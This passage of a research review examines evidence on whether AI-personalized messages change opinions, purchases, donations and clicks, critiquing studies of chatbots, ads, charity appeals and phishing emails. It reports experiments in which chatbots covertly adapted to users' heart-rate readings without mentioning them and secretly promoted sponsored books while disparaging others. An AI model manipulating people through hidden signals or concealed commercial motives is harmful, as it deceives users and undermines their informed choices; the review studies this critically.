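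Most of the opinion change was temporary. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Earlier comparisons of AI with humans had shown no clear advantage for either overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* puts the average difference at 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This average does not measure the effect of personalization, because it compares AI with human persuaders, not tailored AI messages with generic ones. It also does not contradict the later result, which came from newer models instructed to use the most effective known strategy.

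Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the third explanation is right, making many claims would partly replace personalization, because a chatbot that gives Ruth 37 reasons to support a policy does not need to know in advance which one she will care about.

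This could explain why the debates with GPT-4 hinted at a larger benefit from personal data. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the choice of arguments mattered more. Knowing the listener would help less when a model has room for dozens of claims. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could randomly vary both reply length and access to personal data to see whether the data help more when replies are short.

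### Changing minds about genetically modified food

To persuade people on a scientific question, it may be most useful to know what worries them. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot received the person's demographic information, their view of the risks, both, or neither. On average, attitudes toward the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

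| What the chatbot knew | Extra gain over the generic chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| View of the risks | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that personalization works only when it combines the two kinds of information, but their figures do not fully support this. The gain from the combination is close to the sum of the two separate gains, so there is no sign that combining them has an extra effect. The estimates are also imprecise, and the usual correction for three comparisons would raise the smallest p-value from 0.03 to about 0.09.

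Combined information added 0.26 points over the generic chatbot among people who already viewed the food more favorably, and 0.16 points among more skeptical people. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups is too small to show that personalization worked better in one than in the other.

The generic chatbot was also a demanding comparison. Everyone began by choosing a concern, such as health or the environment, and every version of the chatbot responded to it, including the one without a profile. Personalization might have made a bigger difference if the comparison had been a leaflet that could not respond to readers' concerns.

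### Adapting to signals people do not know they are sending

Unlike a fixed profile, a person's reactions change from one reply to the next during a conversation. Wei and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could use these reactions without people knowing. In half of the conversations, the model, GPT-4 Turbo, received figures after each reply showing how much the person's heart-rate and pupil readings had varied, along with their resting levels. The researchers instructed it to guess the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the readings.

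Before participants knew that the chatbot was adapting to the readings, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive with the readings than without them on a seven-point scale. Once they knew, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and could have been due to chance. They still found the adaptation hard to spot, and one said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

People moved an extra 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position when it had the readings. That equals about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than 20 times the gain from profiles in the largest experiment. An effect that size would be remarkable, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because their estimates must be large to reach statistical significance.

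The bigger problem is that the chatbot without readings also lacked the instruction to adapt. In an earlier test, human judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the readings and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone and 3% when it had the readings alone. The main experiment therefore compared a chatbot that visibly adapted with one that mostly did not, so it cannot show whether the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly.

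The adaptation also changed how the chatbot argued. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question when it had the readings, compared with 92% when it did not. Perhaps people found plain statements more persuasive than repeated questions. The replies were at most two sentences long, as in Salvi's debates, so a small change in style could have made a large difference.

False personalization would help separate these explanations. The researchers could keep the instruction to adapt but sometimes give the chatbot another participant's heartbeat readings. If it persuaded people just as well with the wrong readings, its advantage would come from the style of its replies rather than from anything it had learned about the person.

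## Do tailored AI appeals change what people buy, give and rely on?

Tests of AI-written ads and appeals come closer to measuring compliance than opinion experiments do, because buying a phone or giving to charity means spending money, while telling a researcher that a chatbot changed your mind does not. Many of these tests, however, still only ask people what they would do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists many studies of intentions but only a few of real behavior.

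### Ads written for a personality

Some of the earliest evidence comes from four studies published in 2024, in which about 1,500 people judged messages that GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT had written for particular personalities or moral values. The researchers might simply ask for an iPhone ad for a quiet person, or a speech on climate change for someone who values loyalty. They ran 33 tests of whether people favored messages that matched their own personality or values. Thirty results were in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant.

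Most of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people, and only the last study included generic ads. The researchers already had personality scores for its 297 participants, so ChatGPT could write an ad for each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic ad. But the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about $230, and nobody had to pay. The personalized ads had no reliable advantage for a pair of sneakers.

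People's ratings of a message were also a poor guide to what they would spend. When each participant saw only one phone ad and one climate speech, those who got matching messages found them more persuasive but were not reliably willing to pay more for the phone or donate more to the politician.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested whether AI could tailor ads as well as people can. They used four one-line ads for an imaginary phone, two written by GPT-3.5 and two by people. Both the AI and human ads were aimed at people high in openness or high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed. When 400 people picked their favorite of the four, the AI ads got 51.1% of the choices, effectively a tie.

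That result compares authors and does not show that tailoring worked. After seeing the AI's openness ad, people high in openness rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 4.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. But both groups read the same ad, and people who enjoy novelty may be keener on any new phone. The experiment had no generic ad to check this.

The neuroticism ads did not appeal more to the people they targeted. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that worriers want reassurance, and that an ad that reflects their worries without reassuring them may put them off.

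### Ten cents for charity

Caffier and colleagues measured donations of real money in two experiments, with 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant saw six short posts on one page, for six real cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, a post tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and a post tailored to a false profile. Participants received a bonus of only ten cents, which they could keep or divide among the charities.

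The false profile was roughly the reader's opposite. For example, a religious, conservative man over 55 would get a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. This control matters because a writer with a particular audience in mind may write more vividly, which could appeal to anyone. Comparing all three kinds of post helps show whether the style or the fit with the reader makes the difference.

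| Pattern of donations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Personalized and falsely personalized posts both beat generic ones | Having an audience in mind improves the writing |
| Only personalized posts beat generic ones | A good fit helps |
| Falsely personalized posts do worse than the other two | A bad fit hurts, and a good one adds nothing |

The first experiment's results were closest to the bottom row. Personalized posts had no reliable advantage over generic ones, but falsely personalized posts drew less money. Among participants who gave anything, personalized posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the donations than falsely personalized ones (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3).

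The second experiment matched the middle row. Falsely personalized posts received 11.0% of the bonus on average, about the same as the 11.1% for generic posts and less than the 13.7% for personalized ones. False personalization did worse than no personalization on likes and ratings in this experiment but not on donations, although Caffier and colleagues conclude that it did worse in both experiments.

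The researchers think personalization helped in the second experiment but not the first because the second experiment's human writers knew their readers better. In the first, 16 students trained in behavioral science had to write for many different groups. In the second, 164 ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. But the change of writers could have improved only the human posts, because the researchers reused the AI posts from the first experiment. Personalization did not help the human posts detectably more than the AI ones, so part of the difference between the experiments may be chance.

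The gain was also tiny in absolute terms, about a quarter of a cent per post. Whether AI or a human wrote the post mattered about as much as personalization. In the second experiment, AI posts received 13.3% of the bonus and human posts received 10.5%. Because all six charities competed for the same ten cents, the extra money for personalized posts may have come from the other charities. The experiments show that personalization can redirect donations, but not whether it makes people give more in total.

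False personalization reduced the persuasiveness of AI posts more than that of human posts. In the second experiment, readers rated the AI's generic and personalized posts at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, but its falsely personalized posts at 4.55. The three kinds of human post scored between 4.40 and 4.53, with no reliable difference. Perhaps GPT-4.5 used each profile more fully than the human writers did, which made a mismatch easier to notice.

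A charity with unreliable data might therefore do better to have AI write one generic appeal, as Caffier and colleagues recommend. But their false profiles were wrong about nearly everything, while a real database is more likely to get one detail wrong. A charity might easily have Ruth's age wrong, for example, and that could hurt its appeal much less than mistaking her for a young man who hates museums.

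### Live ads on Meta's platforms

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, 2026) ran AI-written ads for a travel article on Meta's platforms in Britain, where people saw them in their ordinary feeds without knowing they were in an experiment. The researchers ran separate campaigns for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults aged 55 and over. Every ad had an image, either alone, with generic text or with one of three kinds of personalized text.

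Some personalized ads changed the tone, for instance by using informal language for young adults. Others added a theme, such as nostalgia for older readers. The rest emphasized parts of the article that the target group might like. The table gives the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved or commented on each ad.

| Audience | Image only | Generic text | Personalized tone | Personalized theme | Personalized emphasis |
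|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

Personalization had no consistent advantage. Across all four audiences, about 22% of people engaged with the personalized ads and about 21% with the generic ones. About 21% also engaged with the image alone, so the generic text seems to have added little. Among older adults, ads with a changed tone did worse than generic ones. But women engaged more with all three kinds of personalized ad than with the generic one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

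But the difference may come from who saw the ads rather than from the text. Meta's testing tool gives each ad its own section of the audience, but the delivery system chooses who within that section sees the ad, as it did in the personality-matched Facebook campaigns of 2017. The women who saw the personalized ads may have been more inclined to click than the women who saw the generic one. In another audience, the same kind of selection could hide a real benefit.

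El Fraihi and colleagues showed that an ad's wording affects who sees it. They ran the ads again without selecting an audience, so Meta's system alone decided whom to show them to. Men made up 63% of viewers when the image had no text, but 54% when the ad had text in a tone meant for women. Emphasizing what might interest young adults raised their share of viewers from 41% to 49%.

Adapting an ad's tone or theme to older adults had the opposite effect, cutting their share of the audience from 14% to 8%. An advertiser who tailors an ad to older people and lets the platform choose who sees it may therefore reach fewer of them than with no text.

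The researchers also showed the ads to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often picked the generic ad as the one they would engage with, but it had no such lead in the live campaigns, so the survey was a poor guide to what people did. Perhaps tailoring for women looks patronizing when shown beside three other versions of the same ad but goes unnoticed in a feed. The live campaigns are limited too, because someone who likes an ad for a travel article may not book a trip.

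### A chatbot that recommends books

The largest effect on a consumer choice came from a chatbot that could talk with customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive after the experiment. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to count as sponsored, without telling the readers.

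| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The chatbots personalized their descriptions of sponsored books far more often than those of other books, and participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had personalized the sponsored descriptions. But the experiment cannot show that personalization caused those choices, because the chatbots decided when to use it. If a sponsored book was a crime novel and the participant loved crime novels, the chatbot could easily write a personal pitch, but the participant might have chosen the book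 anyway. Choosing a sponsored book was also more strongly associated with the chatbot disparaging the other books than with it personalizing the sponsored ones.

The chatbots changed which book people chose without changing how much they valued it. When participants could swap their book for $1, 30% to 39% of each of the five groups kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in each group whose chatbot had promoted books, but most people who had wanted to keep their book still did.

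### When people know that AI wrote it

Few participants in these experiments knew that AI had written the ads and appeals they were reading. To test whether this knowledge matters, Meguellati and colleagues asked 800 people to choose between two complete ads for the imaginary phone, one made by AI and one by humans, and 59.1% preferred the AI ad. Participants then guessed which ad AI had made. Of those who guessed wrong, 71.5% had chosen the AI ad, compared with 50.3% of those who guessed right.

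The researchers call this gap of 21.2 percentage points a detection penalty. They argue that AI ads won even when people recognized them, because 50.3% of those people chose the AI ad, while 40.9% of all participants chose the human ad. That comparison is wrong because it mixes two groups. Everyone had to choose one of two ads, so among people who recognized the AI ad, the other 49.7% chose the human one. The count was 235 to 232, nearly a tie.

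It is also unclear whether recognizing the AI ad put people off. Participants chose an ad before anyone mentioned AI. Those who believe that humans make better ads might then have assumed that a human made their favorite, in which case their preference would have shaped their guess about who made it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who learns about the AI. One of the 2024 studies did so with 471 people who judged personality-matched phone ads. Some learned that AI had written the ads, and others also learned that it had tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably changed people's preference for ads that matched their personality. But each group had only about 160 people, so the study could have missed a moderate change. The disclosures may also have made people like all of the ads less, because the study tested only whether they still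 preferred the matched ones.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) summarizes a field experiment on loan renewals in which disclosure had a much larger effect. Chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers when customers did not know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by about four-fifths. The experiment dates from 2019, when few people had ever had a useful conversation with a chatbot, so disclosure may reduce sales less now.

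Warning people about commercial motives is different from telling them that a message came from AI. In the book experiment, everyone who used a chatbot knew it was one. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and "Sponsored" labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance means following an AI's advice in a decision, and people can do that without trusting the AI very much. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured both in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in Britain about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4,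 which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

Every assistant used the same arguments. Some explained them in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. If Ruth had taken part, the assistant might have said it would draw on her archives background, then compared the barrier's sensors to the humidity monitors in a storeroom. Some assistants also used a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis.

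The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either contextualization or warmth alone reduced this effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both features lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suited a friendly assistant but seemed out of place from a neutral one.

Contextualization may have failed because it changed the explanation without improving the argument. Storeroom monitors have no bearing on how much a city should spend on flood risks. The contextualized answers were also about 21 words longer, and after the researchers accounted for length and readability, neither feature had a reliable effect on its own. The result is evidence against merely adding references to someone's background to an argument, but it doesn't show whether choosing arguments to suit that person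 would help.

Neither feature detectably changed trust or reliance. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to the experts' view. The study had no group that answered twice without talking to the assistant, so it is hard to say how much of this change the assistant caused, but the imbalance suggests that its influence was strong. The decision was also hypothetical, and people might listen to experts more if their own street could flood.

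Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. This is another reason to measure trust and reliance separately.

People have little to worry about when an assistant asks about their work to explain flood barriers, but more when the same details later turn up in an ad. *When AI Conversations Become Advertising Data* (2026) asked 435 social media shoppers in Jordan to imagine telling an AI assistant about their budget and preferences, then seeing an ad on the same site that matched the conversation. People who saw the ad as more personalized found it more useful but were also more worried about privacy. Trust in the system tended to be higher among those who found the ad useful and lower among those who worried about privacy. People who trusted the system more were also more willing to buy.

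This resembles the older marketing research in which personal details could help an ad or provoke a backlash. But all participants read the same story, so the survey can only show which answers were correlated. Someone who likes technology may call an ad personal, useful and trustworthy without any of these opinions causing the others. *When Trust and Privacy Pull in Opposite Directions* reports a similar pattern for shopping with conversational AI, also based on correlations.

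Participants who thought the site explained its use of AI well were not reliably less concerned about privacy, but usefulness was more strongly linked to trust among them. Perhaps an explanation reassures people who already like the ad but reminds everyone else that a company has been reading their conversations.

### Exclusivity in AI-written messages

All of this evidence concerns personalization. A brief search found no experiment that varied only whether an AI-written message claimed exclusivity. The closest work is on scarcity, and it is limited.

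Meguellati and colleagues tested phone ads that each used one of four persuasion principles, and 200 people judged the pair of ads for each principle.

| Principle | Chose the AI ad | Recognized which ad was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (experts recommend it) | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Consensus (many people use it) | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Cognition (it has logical advantages) | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Scarcity (act before it is gone) | 51.5% | 31.0% |

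Both ads in the scarcity pair said that the offer was limited, so the tie shows that people liked the AI's version about as much as the human one, but not whether scarcity works for AI or how many phones either ad would sell. To test whether scarcity helps, the researchers would have needed an ad for the same phone without a limit.

Meguellati and colleagues suggest that the human and AI scarcity ads tied because shoppers distrust urgent offers whoever writes them. They may be right, but the tie may reflect this particular pair of ads more than the scarcity principle. Most people thought the human ad was the AI one, which did not happen with the other principles, and one researcher had picked the AI ads from the output of several models.

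*AI Nudges in E-Commerce* (Toni, 2025) compared shopping with and without scarcity messages in a simulated online store, where 220 people chose a birthday gift for up to $50. Most had help from a GPT-3.5 chatbot that either emphasized scarcity, personalized its suggestions or just answered questions, and the rest had no chatbot. With the scarcity chatbot, 33% put an item in their cart within a minute, the highest rate of any group. That group was also the least satisfied, at 3.8 out of 5. Users of the personalized chatbot rated their satisfaction at 4.3 and browsed for longer.

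The experiment was small, with fewer than 40 people per group. Its measure of impulsive buying also favors scarcity, because warning people that something may sell out gives them a reason to hurry. A person who carefully chose the same gift after three minutes would not have counted as an impulsive buyer. No chatbot combined scarcity with personalization, so the experiment did not test whether the two work better together.

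Low stock also differs from exclusivity. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions "exclusive access", but treats it as one form of scarcity alongside "limited time" and "only a few left". If a model following that description persuaded somebody, we couldn't tell which of the three was responsible.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) separates the claims better. It tests product labels such as "limited edition" and an offer that ends within the hour. But the shoppers are AI agents, and their responses are weak evidence of how Ruth would feel if she learned she was one of only twelve archivists invited to Leeds.

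## Why does personalization raise clicks more than it changes opinions?

Among university employees with public information online, AI personalization raised clicks on simulated phishing emails from 5.9% to 10.4%. In the largest experiment on political opinions, personal data added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4. Part of the gap could come from the units, because the phishing figure is the share of people who clicked and the opinion figure is based on average ratings on a 0–100 scale.

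Personalization still appears to affect clicks much more than opinions when both effects are roughly converted to standard deviations. Suppose people's inclination to click follows a bell curve, and they click when it passes some cutoff. Raising the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% would then take a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. If opinion ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is only a guess, the 0.43-point change in opinion would be about 0.02 standard deviations. The two effects would match only if the standard deviation of opinion ratings were less than 2 points.

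### How much a better fit can add

Tailoring an argument helps only if different arguments work best on different people. Let τ(i,j) be the effect of message j on person i, such as the number of points it moves their opinion. A campaign that knew every τ could send each person their best message, and would gain:

**average over people of each person's largest τ(i,j) − average τ(i,j) of the best single message**

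A hypothetical campaign for more spending on local archives could use an argument about heritage or one about jobs. Half of its readers move 6 points after the heritage argument and 4 after the jobs argument, and for the other half those numbers are swapped.

| Strategy | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same argument for everyone | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 | 5 |
| Right argument for everyone | 1 × 6 | 6 |
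| Right argument for 70% of people | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 | 5.4 |
| Wrong argument for everyone | 1 × 4 | 4 |

Knowing exactly which argument suits each reader adds only one point over sending everyone the same message, because even the wrong argument has most of the right one's effect. If the campaign chooses correctly for 70% of readers, the gain is 0.4 points, and at 50% it is zero. An experiment that compared only the right argument with the wrong one would find a difference of 2 points, twice the most that tailoring can add to a generic message. If the campaign found a third argument that moved every reader 5.5 points, using it for everyone would work better than choosing between the other two with 70% accuracy.

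*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) shows that personalization does not always improve results, even when people respond differently to the same message. In one of its hypothetical examples, a text message works better on some customers than on others but is still the best option for all of them, so targeting gains nothing over sending everyone that message.

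They also derive a formula for two messages whose effects follow a bell curve. Let d be the difference between the messages' average effects, σ the standard deviation of each message's effects across people, and ρ the correlation between a person's responses to the two messages. With s = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), the gain from perfect targeting is s·φ(d/s) − d·[1 − Φ(d/s)], where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. The table applies this formula to invented messages with σ = 2 points.

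| Correlation (ρ) | Difference between averages (d) | Gain from perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 points |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 points |
| 0.9 | 2 | Less than 0.01 points |

The correlation is probably high when two messages make the same case in different words. In the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, the tailored and generic messages shared their core facts and claims and differed only in presentation, according to PsyPost (2026). They found no clear benefit from tailoring, as the formula would predict.

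Trying more messages can also reduce the advantage of targeting over sending everyone the best single message. This happened in some of Shchetkina and Berman's simulations, because a larger set was more likely to contain a message that worked unusually well on everybody. Language models make it easy to tailor messages, but also to write a hundred generic arguments and keep the best.

Research on political messages suggests that targeting usually adds little persuasive effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found in 59 experiments that ads had small effects whoever saw them. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, found that one message could be many times more effective than another, though both effects could still be small. But theories about which messages suit which groups were "at best unreliable".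 A campaign would then gain more from finding a good message than from working out who should get it.

### What targeting has gained in politics

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured the gain directly in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They first tested video ads about an immigration bill and a universal basic income on more than 23,000 people, then used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). More than 5,000 other people then saw either the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall or a random ad, while a control group got only basic information about the policy.

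Ads targeted on one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. Targeting on up to four brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the targeted ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad.

In another experiment, the researchers used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person. This did no better than showing everyone the same well-tested ad, but it clearly beat showing untested ads.

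Targeting can therefore help to change opinions, at least on some issues, but a 70% gain on a small effect adds little. If the best ad moves people 2 points, targeting adds 1.4. The same percentage gain on the chatbots' 9.4 points would be 6.6, far more than personal data added in the chatbot experiment.

Tappin and colleagues also used a model that had learned from thousands of people's reactions to the same ads. GPT-4 lacked this advantage in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts and had to use facts such as age and religion to guess what would convince someone. People may guess badly too. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners struggle to set aside their own reaction to an ad and judge how it will affect people unlike them.

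According to the University of Oxford (2024), Hackenburg thought that either tailoring text was an ineffective strategy or GPT-4 was not good at it. Targeting did work on immigration, which suggests the problem was GPT-4's skill. GPT-4 did use the personal facts, though. Gilbert + Tobin notes that people who got a correctly tailored message were somewhat more likely than readers of the generic one to say their message would convince someone like them. GPT-4 seems to have made its arguments recognizably suited to the reader without making them stronger.

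*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) also drew on tested ads, comparing targeted anti-Biden ads with randomly chosen ones during the 2020 election. Targeting made no difference among partisans, but gained 8.7 points among people with no party who had not yet voted. A random ad is a weaker comparison than the best single ad, so showing everyone the best ad might have produced part of that gain without any targeting.

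The kind of information used for targeting also matters. Shchetkina and Berman applied five common targeting methods to two field experiments in which people got text messages encouraging flu vaccination. Targeting improved on sending everyone the best single text by 4% among about 690,000 Walmart customers, and by 18% among about 75,000 patients of two health systems. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the health systems' extra data, including whether patients had been vaccinated before.

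### A personal detail as evidence about the sender

Before Ruth responds to an unexpected email, she has to judge who wrote it. A personal detail can help her do that even if it adds nothing to the email's argument, and we can calculate how much it helps using Bayes' rule.

Suppose Ruth gets 1,000 unexpected emails with links, and 200 of them (20%) are genuine. Of the genuine emails, 60% mention her glass negatives, compared with 2% of the fraudulent ones. So 120 genuine and 16 fraudulent emails mention the negatives, and an email that mentions them has a 120/136, or 88%, chance of being genuine.

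If fraudsters use AI to find and include the same detail as often as genuine senders do, 480 of the 800 fraudulent emails will contain it. The chance that an email with the detail is genuine then falls to 120/600, or 20%, so the detail no longer helps distinguish genuine emails from fraudulent ones.

| Fraudulent emails with the detail | Chance that an email with the detail is genuine | Chance that an email without it is genuine |
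|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 9% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 33% | 13% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |

If Ruth keeps reading emails as she did when the top row was true, she will be 88% sure that a message is genuine when only 20% of such messages are. The fraudster benefits until she adjusts. One correct detail can take her from near-certain disbelief to near-certain trust, whereas the right argument in the archives campaign moved people 6 points instead of 4. The same detail would do little to persuade her about NATO, because the sender's knowledge of her negatives is not evidence that the alliance works.

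This account fits the survey by Francia and colleagues, in which adding a coworker and a shared project to an email brought a clear gain, but adding a name and job title did not. Strangers can often look up a job title, but they are less likely to know who is working with whom on what. The participants' comments are more ambiguous. They mentioned personalization or relevance in 61% of their explanations of what made an email convincing, but one person's reason was that the email described "something I would be doing often in my job". That could mean the email seemed genuine or just worth opening.

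The university phishing experiment has the same ambiguity, because the model could choose a topic to suit each recipient. The best phishing email may vary from person to person far more than the best argument for sanctions does, so some of the extra clicks may come from a better-suited topic rather than from personal details that serve as proof the email is genuine.

When matching political ads to people helps at all, it seems to help because the ad fits the person. The pop-up warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested did not remove the matched ads' advantage, as they should have if people took a good match as a sign of an honest sender. However, some people may have ignored the pop-ups.

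### How quickly people stop trusting the detail

Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com adjusted quickly to an AI tool for writing cover letters. The link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened within a month of the tool's launch, although workers used it for only about 17% of letters over the whole study. The correlation between tailoring and job offers fell below zero, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%.

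People who read email have fewer messages to compare than employers do, and they also get less feedback. An employer later finds out whether the chosen worker was any good, but if Ruth deletes an email, she may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Her trust in personal details could therefore stay too high for years, although no experiment has measured how quickly such trust falls.

Adjusting also hurts honest senders. Galdin and Silbert simulated the Freelancer.com market with letters that revealed nothing about ability, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Likewise, once Ruth stops treating the negatives as proof, the real organizer's letter looks no more genuine to her than a fraudster's.

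### Other explanations

Clicking a link takes less effort than giving up an opinion, which may explain why some people click without much thought, but not why personalization should add more to clicks. Liking a travel ad also takes almost no effort, yet tailored ads had no consistent advantage in El Fraihi and colleagues' live campaigns. In the beauty campaign on Facebook, matching was associated with more purchases but not with more clicks, the opposite of what the difference in effort would predict.

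A more promising explanation is that personalization attracts attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Opinion experiments pay participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot, so they cannot show whether personalization would have made those people stop scrolling. A phishing email has to compete with everything else in the inbox, and the experiments that added names to subject lines show that even a trivial personal detail can help it do so.

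The studies also compare personalized messages with different baselines. The university's generic phishing emails drew few clicks, while generic AI arguments are already persuasive, so personalization has less to add to them. In the small experiment by Heiding and colleagues, a single email written by an expert did as well as AI emails written for individuals, which weakly supports this explanation within phishing.

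Personalization can still help when the generic message is strong, as when targeted immigration ads beat the best of the tested ads. But the strength of the generic message explains the gap between clicks and opinions better than how little effort a click takes. It also fits the debates with GPT-4, where replies were short and the estimated benefit of personal data was larger.

Phishing emails also use different facts from most political messages. A shared project is a much better clue to what email Ruth might expect than her age is to her views on digital privacy. The flu experiments suggest that relevant facts can make a large difference. But relevance cannot be the whole explanation. The largest opinion experiment gave models people's own reasons for their views and still found a gain of less than half a point, although its generic chatbots could learn those reasons by asking.

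### Comparisons that would separate them

These explanations can all be partly true, and existing experiments usually change several things at once. Each comparison below changes one.

| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the sender | Personalized and generic emails from a stranger, and the same emails through a channel people already trust | Personal details help less in the trusted channel |
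| Better fit | Emails on the recipient's own subject, with and without personal details | Both get about as many clicks |
| Low cost | The same emails asking for a click or for a long form | Personalization helps less with the form |
| Attention | Political arguments sent to ordinary inboxes and to people paid to read them | Personalization helps more in inboxes |
| Weak generic message | Personalized emails against a typical generic email and against the best of many | Personalization helps less against the best one |
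| Better facts | Emails and political arguments written from demographics, or from facts about the recipient's work and daily life | Facts about work and daily life help more in both |

The trusted-channel test would need a request that many people turn down even when they know it is genuine, such as joining a committee. If nearly everyone already clicks on a message from their own manager, personal details can hardly raise the click rate, whatever the reason they normally work.

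To measure opinion change in the inbox test, researchers would have to survey everyone later, including people who never opened the message. If they surveyed only those who opened it, they would miss any benefit from attracting more readers. They would also be comparing different kinds of people, because a personalized subject line may draw in readers who would have ignored a generic one.

### Is exclusivity more like fit or proof?

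No experiment has tested this, so the answer is an inference from the older research. The appeal of an exclusive offer seems to depend on how well it fits the person. Some people like being one of twelve people invited, while people who define themselves through their groups may prefer an invitation open to everyone. The best message therefore differs between people, as the targeting formula requires. A sender who knew which invitation each person preferred might gain something, though perhaps no more than the archives campaign did.

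A claim of exclusivity is weak evidence of who sent a message because anyone can type it. It may even count against the sender. If 5% of genuine emails and 15% of fraudulent ones made such a claim, seeing it should lower Ruth's estimate of the probability that an email is genuine from 20% to about 8%. "One of twelve" becomes more convincing when the organizer adds that he chose her for her work on glass negatives, but the personal detail provides the added evidence.

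Exclusive information is different. When the beef buyers heard that news of a shortage came from the importer's own contacts, they had a reason to think it was true. This is like the Bayes example, except that the evidence is about whether the news is accurate, not who sent it.

Exclusivity might also delay the learning that makes people more skeptical. If Ruth believes that only eleven other archivists got her invitation, she has little reason to ask the colleague at the next desk, who may have received the same one.

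## What do current persuasion evaluations test?

Most of the persuasion tests that AI developers run on new models measure how well a model persuades someone it has no information about, and some involve no human participants. The tests are not designed to separate the effect of personalization from that of perceived exclusivity.

### Tests on people

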